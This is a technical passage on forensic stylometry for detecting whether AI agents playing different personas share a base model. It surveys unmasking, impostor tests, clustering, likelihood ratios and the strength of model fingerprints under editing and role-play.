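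An investigator who finds a transcript online can't run the original agents again. The nearest substitute is to write prompts that imitate the personas, give them to several candidate models with the same question, and use the replies as the reference population. The match will be imperfect, since the original system prompts may have contained style instructions that the investigator can't see.

### Unmasking

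Once the texts are ready, an analyst needs a rule for reaching a verdict. A classifier can be trained to tell apart works by the same author, so its success in telling two agents apart doesn't show that they have different sources. In *Measuring Differentiability* (Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow, 2007), a classifier using the 250 most common words could distinguish Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables* from the work of Herman Melville, from that of James Fenimore Cooper, and from Hawthorne's own other work, with more than 98% accuracy in each case. A few words accounted for the difference from Hawthorne's other work, including "he", which is more frequent in *The Scarlet Letter*, and "she", which is more frequent in *Gables*.

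Unmasking, which Koppel and Schler had introduced in 2004, measures how deep such a difference goes. Applied to two agents, it works as follows.

1. Cut each agent's pooled text into chunks of at least 500 words.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of chunks apart by the rates of the 250 most common words, and measure its accuracy on chunks left out of the training.
3. Delete the three words that point most strongly to one agent and the three that point most strongly to the other.
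4. Repeat the training and deletion about ten times, recording the accuracy each time.
5. Compare the resulting curve with curves from pairs whose sources are known.

If one author wrote both texts, a few words should account for most of the difference, so a classifier's accuracy in telling the texts apart should fall quickly once those words are removed. If two authors wrote them, accuracy falls slowly because many other words still distinguish the texts. Koppel and colleagues tested this on 21 nineteenth-century books by ten authors. They left out each book in turn and used the rest to train a second classifier to recognise same-author accuracy curves. It correctly classified 19 of 20 same-author pairs and 181 of 189 different-author pairs.

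The method suits personas that differ in a few obvious habits. If the Poet says "I" and uses contractions while the Economist does neither, the first few rounds will remove most of the words involved. Koppel and colleagues studied one such case. Ben Ish Chai, a rabbi in nineteenth-century Baghdad, published a collection of legal opinions that he said he had found in an archive, though historians think he wrote them himself and may have disguised his style. The collection differed most from his acknowledged opinions in its sign-off phrases. Once unmasking had removed these and other markers, accuracy fell far below that for four other rabbis.

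Personas that change the form of writing are much harder to trace to one model. Kestemont, Luyckx and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Verification Using Unmasking*, tested unmasking on five playwrights who also wrote prose. Its verdicts on whether two works shared an author were 96% accurate for two prose works, 84% for two plays, and 77% for a play and a prose work. The 77% is barely better than the 76% that answering "different" every time would have scored, because most of the pairs were by different authors. By a count from their list of works, 120 of the 506 verdicts on a play and a prose work concerned works by one author, and unmasking got only 19 of those right.

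The individual curves show why the method failed. For a play and a novel by Harold Pinter, accuracy fell from 100% to 75% in ten rounds, as the theory predicts. For a play and a novel by David Mamet, it fell only to 89%, close to the 92% for a Pinter play and a Mamet novel. Comparing a Poet that answers in verse with an Economist on the same model could easily produce a curve like Mamet's.

Unmasking also needs a lot of text. Kestemont and colleagues used only works of at least 10,000 words, because earlier research had found the method less reliable below that length. In *Generalizing Unmasking for Short Texts* (2019), Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues reduced the requirement to about 4,000 words per text, the length of ten 400-word debate speeches. They drew words at random from each text to build 30 artificial chunks of 700 words, and averaged several runs to smooth the curves.

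The program's same-author verdicts were 83% correct when it answered every case, and all correct when it answered only the half in which it was most confident. But the test contained only 40 same-author pairs, and the program identified about 16 of them at the stricter setting. Sixteen correct verdicts without an error are compatible with a true error rate as high as 17%.

Thresholds from these studies don't carry over to AI agents. In the experiment on nineteenth-century books, accuracy for every same-author pair was below 89% after six rounds. If different AI models write more alike than different novelists do, accuracy for a different-model pair may also fall below 89%. An analyst needs new example curves from known same-model and different-model pairs, with the two agents in each pair playing different personas.

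### The impostors method

For shorter texts, analysts can use the impostors method, described in Koppel and Winter's *Determining if two documents are written by the same author* (2014). It tests whether two texts are closer to each other than either is to a set of decoys by other authors. The method repeats the comparison with many random subsets of the features, because texts by the same author should remain closest to each other when the features change, while an accidental match depends on a few of them.

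Suppose X is the Prosecutor's text and Y is the Poet's. The analyst collects decoys that resemble Y, picks a random subset of the features, and checks whether Y or one of the decoys is closest to X. After repeating this many times with new subsets, the analyst counts how often Y came closest and declares a match if the count passes a threshold. The analyst should also run the test in the other direction, with decoys that resemble X.

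Koppel, Schler and Argamon tried this on 1,000 pairs of blog posts, X and Y, each exactly 500 words long. In half the pairs, the same author wrote both posts. For each pair, they found the 250 posts most similar to Y, chose 25 of these at random as decoys, and ran 100 rounds using character sequences as features. They declared a match if Y came closest to X in at least 11 rounds. If Y were no more like X than the decoys were, it would come closest in about four rounds. The method classified 87.3% of the pairs correctly, though they called it "somewhat speculative".

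The choice of decoys largely determines what the test detects. For the Prosecutor and the Poet, the decoys should be Poets on other models answering the same question. Prosecutor decoys would probably be closer to X because they share its role, and the analyst would miss a true match. If human poets wrote the decoys, the Poet might win every round because it and the Prosecutor are both AI. A decoy that secretly runs on the same model as X would take votes away from Y. Because the number of base models is limited, a hundred decoys may come from no more than ten of them.

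The method can fail when different authors share a strong style. Nagy's *Bootstrap Distance Imposters* (2024) tested a version of it on 200 problems drawn from horror fiction in the style of H.P. Lovecraft, a fair human counterpart to several models playing one persona. Every match it declared was correct, but it missed most of the true matches, and its F1 score was only 0.148.

Nagy's version records how much closer the candidate is than the nearest decoy in each round, instead of counting wins. If the differences centre on a negative value, the text is more like one of the decoys. If they centre on zero, the author may be someone outside the test. A wide spread means the match depends heavily on which features the program happened to pick. For role-played agents, a wide spread could mean that a few of the persona's favourite words are producing the match.

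The impostors method can also serve as a filter before unmasking. On the nineteenth-century books, a simpler form of the impostors method wrongly accepted 64 of 189 different-author pairs but missed only one of 20 same-author pairs. When Koppel and colleagues required both methods to agree, they made no false matches and missed two true ones.

### Clustering when there are no candidates

Unmasking and the impostors method each test one pair of texts at a time. Someone with texts from forty accounts may instead want to know how many authors wrote them. Clustering suits this question because it groups the texts by similarity without any labels.

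A common way to choose the number of groups uses the silhouette. For each text, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its group and b its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A text's silhouette score is close to 1 if the text clearly belongs in its group, and negative if it is closer to another group. The analyst divides the texts into two groups, then three, then four, and keeps the division with the highest average score. But the score is undefined for a single group, so this procedure always produces at least two groups, even if all the agents share one source. The analyst has to test that possibility separately, for example by running the same procedure on a set of agents known to share a model.

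Iakovlev and Littvay used the silhouette to check how well texts grouped by author on a map. They counted three-character sequences in 167 short reports by Congressional Research Service analysts and reduced the counts to a two-dimensional map. The three most prolific analysts formed almost completely separate groups, and the average silhouette for the top seven was 0.47. When they pooled all 1,109 legal reports, long and short, the silhouette for the most prolific analysts was still 0.41, but several analysts appeared in more than one place on the map, most likely because long and short reports follow different templates. Labelling the same map by topic gave a silhouette of −0.31, so topic didn't explain the groups.

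Role-play is likely to split one model's writing into several clusters, just as Fernando Pessoa's poems formed one cluster for each name he used. Counting clusters could therefore overestimate the number of models. It can also underestimate it, because heavy editing or a shared house style can hide differences between writers. Iakovlev and Littvay could separate Donald Trump's scripted speeches from his improvised ones, but couldn't identify the individual speechwriters of the scripted ones. Before applying clustering to unknown agents, an analyst should run it on a crossed set, in which each model plays every persona, and check whether the clusters match the models or the personas.

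The number of texts matters more for clustering than their length. The method separated groups even among tweets, and reports by analysts who had written only six or seven short ones still formed recognisable, though looser, groups. But the two-dimensional maps depend on settings that Iakovlev and Littvay varied with the size of the collection. Anyone running the test should fix these settings in advance, using texts with known sources.

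### From a score to a probability

None of these methods directly gives the probability that two agents share a model. The manual for a popular implementation of the impostors method, Eder's *imposters {stylo}*, calls its score a "probability", but Nagy warns against treating it as one. The score is a share of votes, and its meaning depends on how long the texts are and how close the decoys are. If the Poet wins 80 of 100 rounds, that doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that it shares the Prosecutor's model.

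Forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio to express the strength of such evidence:

LR = P(score | same model) / P(score | different models).

A ratio of 16 means that the score is sixteen times as probable if the agents share a model as if they don't. It updates whatever odds the investigator had beforehand:

odds after the test = odds before the test × LR.

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) used logistic regression to convert raw scores into log-likelihood ratios. A positive value supports a shared author, a negative value supports different authors, and a value near zero is inconclusive. For role-played agents, the regression should be fitted to same-model and different-model pairs from the crossed design, with two different personas in each pair.

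Human texts are a poor substitute, as the high LUAR similarity between Qwen and GLM-4 showed. A possible reason is that LUAR reacts to general signs of machine writing, which any two AI agents would share. Zeng and Nini suggested this after an experiment in which GPT-4o imitated employees of the energy company Enron. LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for these imitations than for real emails by other employees.

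When a test gives only "match" or "no match", the likelihood ratio of a match is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Suppose that a test detects 80% of same-model pairs and wrongly matches 5% of different-model pairs. The ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If the investigator thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a shared model, then in 1,000 such cases 100 pairs would share a model and 900 wouldn't. The test would match 80 of the 100 and 45 of the 900. Of the 125 matches, 80 would be correct, so

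P(same model | match) = 80 / 125 = 64%.

The same match would raise a prior of 1% to only 14% and a prior of 50% to 94%. A failure to match would lower a prior of 10% to about 2.3%.

The prior has to come from outside the style test, for instance from account records or the share of agents on a platform that run on the same popular model. The false-alarm rate has to be measured on texts like those in the case. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly labelled one of 9,687 human texts as AI-written (0.01%). On 812 recent news articles that a commercial detector had classed as human, it labelled 0.5% as AI-written. Some of those articles may have been AI-written, but an investigator who relied on the 0.01% figure could still have underestimated the false-alarm rate by a large factor.

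### Many agents, many comparisons

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents form 45. If all ten run on different models and the false-alarm rate is 5% per pair, the expected number of false matches is 45 × 0.05 = 2.25. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 90%, so an investigator who compared all ten agents and reported only the closest pair would usually be reporting a false match.

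False matches may also form convincing patterns. Each agent appears in nine of the 45 comparisons, so an agent with an unremarkable style may match several others and look like the centre of a network. Checking whether the results are consistent can catch some of these errors. If the Poet shares a model with the Economist, and the Economist with the Prosecutor, then all three must share it. A clear non-match between the Poet and the Prosecutor would mean that at least one of the three results is wrong. In the experiment on nineteenth-century books, unmasking produced a similar contradiction by attributing Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor* to each of her two sisters.

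The usual correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false match among 45 pairs below 5%, each pair needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.11%, or one in 900. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It applies that limit to the strongest match, then divides the 5% by 44 for the next strongest, by 43 for the one after that, and so on, stopping at the first match that fails.

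A threshold this strict will miss more true matches, and setting one takes a large experiment. The design with six models and eight personas has 840 pairs that share neither, so a false-match rate of one in 900 would produce less than one false match on average, which is too few to measure the rate. A more practical approach is to treat the first matches as leads, collect new text from those agents on new questions, and retest only those pairs. A chance match is unlikely to recur in new text, but retesting doesn't help if the original match came from a shared instruction in the agents' prompts.

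## How recognisable a model's own style is

Style can reveal that two agents run on one model only if that model writes differently from others. Researchers have mostly measured this without personas, by giving several models the same prompts and testing how well a classifier can tell the replies apart. The regularities that distinguish a model's replies are its fingerprint. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, distinguish fingerprints, which are intrinsic to a model, from watermarks, which someone deliberately embeds. A developer can check for a watermark with a secret key, but an analyst looking for a fingerprint can only compare the text with reference texts, so the conclusion is probabilistic.

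### Word choice

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) found large differences between models. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, they collected 11,000 replies from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), using the same prompts for all five. They fine-tuned a text-embedding network on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

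To find out which features of the text identified the model, the researchers altered the text in steps and trained a new classifier each time. Without punctuation and formatting, accuracy was still 95.1%. When they also shuffled the words of each reply, it fell only to 88.9%, but shuffling the letters reduced it to 39.1%. Most of what identifies a model is therefore which words it uses and how often, which Burrows's Delta also measures. Claude, for instance, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other four models.

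A much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on the TF-IDF weights of single words and word pairs, reached 85.5% accuracy. The phrases that helped it most included "certainly" and "such as" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. A classifier still identified the right model 73.1% of the time when the researchers kept only formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, and replaced all other text with a placeholder.

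Single features can differ widely too. Rudnicka and Juzek found that contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1.2 to more than 30 per 1,000 words among the models in their 2026 group, which all wrote on the same topics. They also describe an earlier study by Rudnicka that applied Delta to texts about diabetes. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts had a Delta distance of 0.92 from ChatGPT's full set and 1.49 from Gemini's. A tenth of Gemini's texts had a distance of 0.84 from Gemini's full set and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. The same-model distances are slightly too small because each full set includes the sample, but they are still well below the distances between models.

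### What survives editing

People often edit a model's output, and an operator who wants to hide a shared model has a reason to. Modarres and colleagues tested how much editing a model's stylistic fingerprint can withstand, using one model from each of eight families, including Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Each model answered 799 prompts once. They then used a logistic regression to identify which model wrote each reply, testing it on prompts that were not in its training data. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

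The table gives the percentage of replies that the classifier attributed correctly. Each column shows a different set of features: layout and punctuation counts, grammar and vocabulary statistics, words and character n-grams, a general text embedding, and all of these combined. The second, third and fourth rows are cumulative.

| Version of the reply | Layout | Grammar | Words | Embedding | Combined |
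|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| First and last words cut | 48.8 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Formatting removed as well | 41.9 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
| Capitals and punctuation removed as well | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrased, then stripped of all the above | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

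Stripping the text halved the accuracy of layout features and reduced that of words and character n-grams by about a sixth. Full paraphrase reduced accuracy less than stripping did, possibly in part because the paraphrasing model, GPT-4o mini, had instructions to keep the tone, length and broad organisation while changing the wording and sentence structure throughout. Paraphrasing and stripping together lowered the combined accuracy to 55.9%, still more than four times the chance rate.

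Asking the models themselves to write differently has even less effect. Sun and colleagues' classifier could normally identify which of four small open models had written a reply 96.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 93.0% when the prompts required one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they required plain text without lists or bold type.

The same researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite the five chat models' replies. Classifiers trained on the rewritten text identified the original model for 91.4% of paraphrases, 91.8% of translations into Chinese and 58.1% of one-paragraph summaries. Translation replaces every English word, so much of what the classifiers detected in the translations must come from what the model chose to say, such as how much detail it gave and which points it included. These choices are less useful for comparing agents whose personas tell them to say different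 things.

These figures also depend on the classifiers having been trained on thousands of replies rewritten in the same way. An investigator who finds an edited transcript usually won't know how it was edited or have labelled examples of that editing.

### Length and task

A model's style is much harder to recognise in a short passage. Modarres and colleagues tested their classifier on 50-word excerpts from replies of at least 400 words that had been both paraphrased and stripped. It was right about 22% of the time with excerpts from the beginning or middle of a reply and 27% with excerpts from the end, compared with about 50% for the full reply.

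Sun and colleagues found that the first token of an unedited text was enough to identify the model that wrote it with about 50% accuracy, because models tend to begin in characteristic ways. A careful comparison of agents requires removing greetings and stock openings, which also removes this clue.

Fingerprints carry over fairly well to new prompts. When Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three of four prompt collections, each time testing it on the one left out, it averaged 75.5%, about six points lower than when it was trained on all four. It scored higher on the two collections that came from the same source (84.2% and 81.4%) than on the other two (68.6% and 67.9%).

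The 68.6% is an average over five tasks. The classifier correctly attributed 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, 87.8% of creative writing and 84.7% of explanations, but only 35.9% of rewritten passages and 39.4% of texts that combined four source notes. In the last two tasks the prompt supplies much of the content and structure, so the model has fewer choices. The sugar panel is a favourable case for stylometry because its agents argue freely. Agents that condense reports or revise each other's drafts would be much harder to tell apart.

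Some models are also easier to recognise than others. The classifier recognised Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40 of its syntheses and 30 of its 40 rewritten passages, but GPT-4.1 in only six syntheses and five rewritten passages. However, these are hit rates, so a classifier that labelled too many texts as Claude would also score highly on Claude.

Models also have recognisable styles in other languages, but an analyst needs reference texts in the same language as the text being analysed. When a classifier was trained and tested on the same language, its accuracy on unedited replies was 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese. When it was trained on one language and tested on another, using features that excluded words and character n-grams, its accuracy averaged 33.4%.

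### Anonymous agents in a political pipeline

Most of these experiments used ordinary questions to a chat assistant. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested text from TRUST, which judges political statements and is closer to the sugar panel. In TRUST, three agents normally argue as a critical, a balanced and a charitable advocate, and a supervisor then scores the statement's credibility. The system hides the agents' names because earlier research suggested that models may favour agents they recognise as fellow AI models. Dietrich tested whether the agents' style could still identify them.

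He had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analyse 55 political statements five times. A fifth class, labelled "unknown", contained analyses by a Qwen model and a Llama model. He then fine-tuned T5, a small language model, to identify the source of each analysis. On 24 new statements, its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five classes, was 0.978. The class scores ranged from 0.945 for Gemini to 1 for Claude and Mistral. Because the classifier had trained on labelled examples of the "unknown" class, the result doesn't show how it would classify text from a model that wasn't in its training data.

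More importantly for role-play, all the models had the same analytical system prompt, so the experiment shows that a classifier can tell models apart when they write in the same role. It doesn't test whether Claude's style as the critical advocate resembles its style as the charitable one.

Much of the classifier's success came from training on many examples. Dietrich measured the TF-IDF cosine similarity between pairs of analyses. Two analyses of different statements averaged 0.104 when the same model wrote both and 0.082 when different models did. The standard deviations were 0.034 and 0.048, so the AUC is only about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. By that estimate, comparing two texts directly was not much better than guessing, while a trained classifier could sort the same kind of text almost perfectly. In cross-validation on statements the classifier had not seen, F1 was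 0.866 with about 220 training texts and 0.977 with about 440.

### Naming a model without a list

The classifiers so far chose from a short list that always included the right answer. Desai and colleagues instead gave five leading models one text at a time, with no list, tools or examples, and asked which model had written it. The test set contained 2,542 English stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers.

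Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right about 98% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 59% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 29%. On texts from the other eight developers, accuracy fell to 35% for Fable, 20% for Opus and 12% or less for the other three models.

The 35% is an average of very uneven results. Fable identified 92% of the texts by Mistral Large 3 but none by Moonshot's Kimi K3. The three best detectors credited Claude with at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Fable had recognised 93% of the texts by Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, so the company's style seems to have changed since then. US agencies report that Moonshot trained K3 on output from Claude.

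A check with Burrows's Delta supports this. Desai and colleagues calculated it from the 150 most common words and 16 measurements of punctuation, sentences and formatting. When they randomly split one model's texts into two halves, the halves were about 0.2 apart. Kimi K3 was no more than 0.24 from the nearest Claude model. By this measure, an agent running on Kimi K3 and one running on Claude could look almost like two agents running on the same model.

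Because of such confusions, a high hit rate doesn't make a detector's answer reliable. When Fable answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51% of the time, and when it answered "OpenAI", 39%. These percentages depend on the mix of texts, and 21 of the 34 models came from the eight smaller developers. The likelihood ratio depends less on this mix. Fable answered "Anthropic" for 99.3% of Anthropic's texts and about 13% of everyone else's, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.7, useful evidence but much weaker than the 99.3% hit rate suggests.

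The detectors also explained their answers, and the best three largely agreed about each developer's style. They described GPT as hedging its claims and leaving out the comma before the last item in a list. They associated Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around its dashes, and Gemini with strings of adjectives and a mix of curly and straight quotation marks.

### Close relatives

Recognising the developer is easier than recognising the model. Fable named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same developer instead. This is partly because its training data can have included little text by new models. A developer's models also have similar styles. In the Delta comparison, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own developer in all three kinds of text.

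Even a classifier trained on examples of both models can struggle to tell them apart. Modarres and colleagues tried to separate pairs of models within a family, where guessing is right half the time. For the six pairs among four Llama models, accuracy with the combined features was between 61% and 72%, and it was lowest for two sizes of Llama 3.1. After they paraphrased and stripped the replies, accuracy fell to between 55% and 60%.

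In other families, accuracy at telling two models apart varied widely. It was 62% for the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 94% for two releases of Mistral Small. Accuracy at telling a distilled model from the larger model it had learned from was 99.6% in one case, but 75% and 78% in two others. A shared name or ancestry therefore doesn't reliably predict how similar two models will sound.

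If the Prosecutor and the Poet on the sugar panel ran on two sizes of Llama 3.1, an analyst might well conclude from a style test that they shared a model. That would be wrong, because the two sizes have different weights, but the match would still reflect their common origin. To rule out this error, an analyst has to include sibling models among the different-model pairs when setting the threshold.

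### Why models have fingerprints

A prompt leaves many small choices to the model's weights, such as whether to open a sentence with "but" or "however". A reply of a few hundred words contains so many of these choices that a classifier can tell two models apart even if they differ only slightly on each one. Suppose two models differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of 100 independent habits. Combining all 100 separates the models by √100 × 0.2 = 2 standard deviations, which is enough for a classifier to pick the right one 84% of the time. Real habits are correlated, so the gain is smaller, but this is why long lists of ordinary words work better than a few striking phrases.

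Much of the difference between two models' probabilities comes from their training data. Sun and colleagues took versions of Llama and Gemma that had only been pre-trained and fine-tuned both on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. Developers normally fine-tune on different data, which helps keep their models distinct.

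Pre-training alone gives a model a recognisable style. Among four models with no other training, a classifier identified the right one 87.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. Post-training then changes the style so much that the same method could tell the pre-trained and post-trained versions of one Qwen model apart with 96.8% accuracy. Post-training also seems to produce most of the formatting habits, since formatting such as headings and lists was enough to identify the post-trained models 77.7% of the time but the pre-trained ones only 38.5%.

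Modarres and colleagues cite *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, by Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), as evidence that models trained on the same data can be recognisably different even when only details of training vary, such as the random initial weights or the order of the data. A likely explanation is that many settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well. Each training run ends at one of these settings, and each setting produces slightly different word choices where the choice matters little, such as between "but" and "however". If so, a model can have a fingerprint even if its developer didn't give it a distinctive personality.

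Small changes to existing weights can also be detectable. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on 1,200 mathematics problems at a time, using LoRA, which adds a small, adjustable update to the original weights. They varied the strength of the update from 5% to 100% and had each version answer the general prompts from the main experiment. The stronger the update, the easier it was to tell a version from the original. Averaged over all strengths, a classifier that used words and character n-grams was right 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Its accuracy fell to 52% and 57% when it had to separate versions with neighbouring strengths.

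In the other experiments, researchers reached the models through companies' services, where the software around a model may also affect the text, so they can't be sure that the weights alone produce the fingerprint. The LoRA experiment reduces this uncertainty because it changed only the weights and kept the prompts and settings the same. The surrounding software is also a problem for an investigator, because one model could write somewhat differently through two services.

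Sampling settings seem to have little effect on a model's style. Sun and colleagues generated replies from one Llama model at five settings of temperature, which controls how often the program picks less likely words. A classifier identified the right temperature 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Giving the Poet a higher temperature than the Economist would therefore do little to hide that they ran on the same model.

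## What a change of role alters and what it leaves

Classifiers can tell models apart when the models all write as ordinary assistants or all take the same analytical role. The sugar panel is harder because the Prosecutor and the Poet have different roles and will write differently even if they share a model. A program could tell the two agents apart and also detect a common source in their writing, so experiments on role-play that seem to disagree may only differ in which of these they test.

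### Separable voices and separate sources

Suppose that every agent writes about the same subject at the same length. The rate of a given word in an agent's text is then an overall average plus four shifts. The base model causes one shift, the persona another, and the way that particular model plays that particular persona a third. The rest is chance. Let M, P, C and N be the variances of these shifts, in that order, across many models and personas. If the shifts are independent, the average squared difference between two agents is

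- 2(P + C + N) when one model plays two personas
- 2(M + C + N) when two models play one persona
- 2(M + P + C + N) when two models play two personas.

Two agents on one model have voices that can be told apart if P + C is large compared with N. Their common source is detectable if M is large enough to measure, because sharing a model reduces the average squared difference by 2M.

With invented values of 4 for P and 1 for each of the others, the three results are 12, 6 and 14. The persona then matters much more than the model, but an analyst with enough words and enough text could still detect the difference between 12 and 14. So evidence that personas write very differently (a large P) is not evidence that M is small.

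### What a persona changes

Personas clearly affect what an agent talks about and how it frames the subject. In *LLMpedia*'s persona experiment, models wrote encyclopedia articles under a neutral scientific persona, a left-leaning one and a conservative one. The comparison used 30 subjects for each model and topic, all with an article under each of the three personas. In articles on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, words critical of colonial rule, such as "exploitation" and "plunder", occurred 3.5 times per 1,000 words under the left-leaning persona and 2.1 times under the conservative one. Political views have much less bearing on quantum physics, and only one difference in vocabulary was statistically significant in articles on that topic.

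The phrasing changed as well. Two versions of the same article shared only 4% to 17% of their three-word sequences. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because even a trivial rewording of the prompt might have changed many of the phrases.

The size of a persona's effect also depends on the model. When GPT-5 mini wrote about one subject under two personas, only 2% to 6% of the section headings were the same, compared with 77% to 98% for Llama 3.3. Both models received the same persona instructions, so this is a large effect of the kind C represents. An analyst who compared agents by their headings would find that Llama's personas resembled each other but GPT's did not, although each set came from a single model.

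*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) compared the effects of persona and model. Olejnik gave eight political personas to four small models, which wrote 11,520 replies to discussions on a Reddit debating forum. A language model then scored each reply on how well it matched the persona's communication style, tone and political stance, and separately on how well it expressed the persona's ideology. Differences between the four models accounted for at most 5.1% of the variation in the average scores. Olejnik concluded that the design of the persona explains an agent's behaviour better than the choice of model.

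That conclusion applies to qualities that the prompt specified and the judge was told to look for. If four models can all follow an instruction to be sarcastic, they will get similar scores for sarcasm, whatever their other habits. The models differed much more in how well they kept to the requested length of about 300 characters. The share of replies within a fifth of that length ranged from 3% for Qwen3 to 25% for Gemini Nano when the models replied directly to a post, and from 20% to 59% when they replied to a counter-argument. Length is a poor clue to authorship because an operator can easily change it, but the contrast shows that models can play a character almost equally well and still differ in other ways.

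### How distinct one model's personas become

A single model can play characters whose writing a simple program can tell apart, but some models do this much better than others. Konnelly and colleagues had eight simulated customers each talk with five customer-service agents. They wrote every persona in two ways. One version described the customer, so the Anxious Inquirer was hesitant, repetitive, apologetic and in need of reassurance. The other specified how the customer writes, which for the Anxious Inquirer meant high rates of hedging, politeness and questions. It also added rules, some restating the style as commands and others counteracting the model's usual assistant manner.

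Each comparison was between two conversations from the same model and used the cosine similarity of their TF-IDF-weighted character n-grams. The AUC here measures how well these similarities separate same-persona pairs from different-persona pairs, so a high AUC means the model's personas have distinct writing styles.

| Model playing the customers | Personas described | Personas specified by style |
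|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.565 | 0.670 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.651 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.449 | 0.636 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.517 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.483 | 0.593 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.481 | 0.482 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.403 | 0.426 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning | 0.408 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.417 | 0.414 |

Even a description changed some habits. On Claude Sonnet 5, for example, the rank correlation between the intended and actual message lengths of the described customers was 0.67. Specifying the style made the customers more distinct on all the Claude and GPT models but hardly changed the scores of the four Google set-ups, which also failed to follow the specified rates. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rank correlation between the rates in the prompt and those in the text averaged 0.02 across the eight features, compared with 0.63 for Claude Opus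 5. Konnelly and colleagues attribute this to the model family. On the other three Google set-ups, the correlation was about zero even for message length, which might also mean that the instructions were not reaching the models properly.

In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, removing the block of rules lowered the AUC from 0.652 to 0.518, while the descriptive personas scored 0.453. About two thirds of the improvement over the descriptive personas depended on the rules, though the test doesn't separate the effect of the commands about style from that of the rules against the assistant manner. Konnelly and colleagues think that without the block the model falls back on its assistant voice.

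Personas with conspicuous habits were the easiest to separate. On Claude Opus 5, the average similarity between two of the Anxious Inquirer's conversations was 0.595, compared with 0.381 between its conversations and those of other customers. The Busy Multitasker's conversations were less similar to each other (0.193) than to those of other customers (0.238). This persona writes short messages, and two short texts share few character sequences even when they have the same author.

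### Scores below chance

Several scores in the table are well below 0.5, which would normally mean that a persona resembles other personas more than itself. The subject of the conversations probably explains this. Each persona went through the same five scenarios, such as booking an appointment, once with each customer-service agent. Two conversations by the same persona therefore always had different scenarios, while conversations by different personas sometimes shared one.

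The size of this effect can be worked out. Eight personas and five scenarios give 40 conversations per customer-service agent. These form 80 same-persona pairs and 700 different-persona pairs, and in 140 of the 700 the two conversations share a scenario. Suppose that the personas had no effect on style and that a shared scenario always made two conversations more similar. A same-persona pair would then score lower than all 140 of those pairs and would beat the other 560 half the time. The AUC would be

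(140 × 0 + 560 × 0.5) / 700 = 0.40.

The lowest score in the table is 0.403. The similarities for individual personas are consistent with this. With the style-based prompts, all eight personas on all four Google set-ups were less similar to themselves than to other personas. If neither topic nor persona had an effect, about half of these 32 comparisons should have shown a persona to be more similar to itself.

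Topic still affects the AUC, although Konnelly and colleagues argue that it cancels out because every persona had the same scenarios. That design does stop any persona from having a subject of its own. Their check, which shuffled the persona labels across all the conversations, could not have revealed the problem because it puts same-scenario pairs into both groups at the same rate, which brings the AUC back to 0.5. Shuffling the labels within each scenario would have shown the true baseline.

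Leaving out the same-scenario pairs could make the successful personas look more distinct. Claude Opus 5's score of 0.67 would be between 0.67, if scenarios have no effect, and 0.84, if a shared scenario always outweighs a shared persona. Gemma's 0.403 would be between 0.40 and 0.50. So Opus gave its customers fairly distinct voices, while this measure could not separate the voices Gemma gave them.

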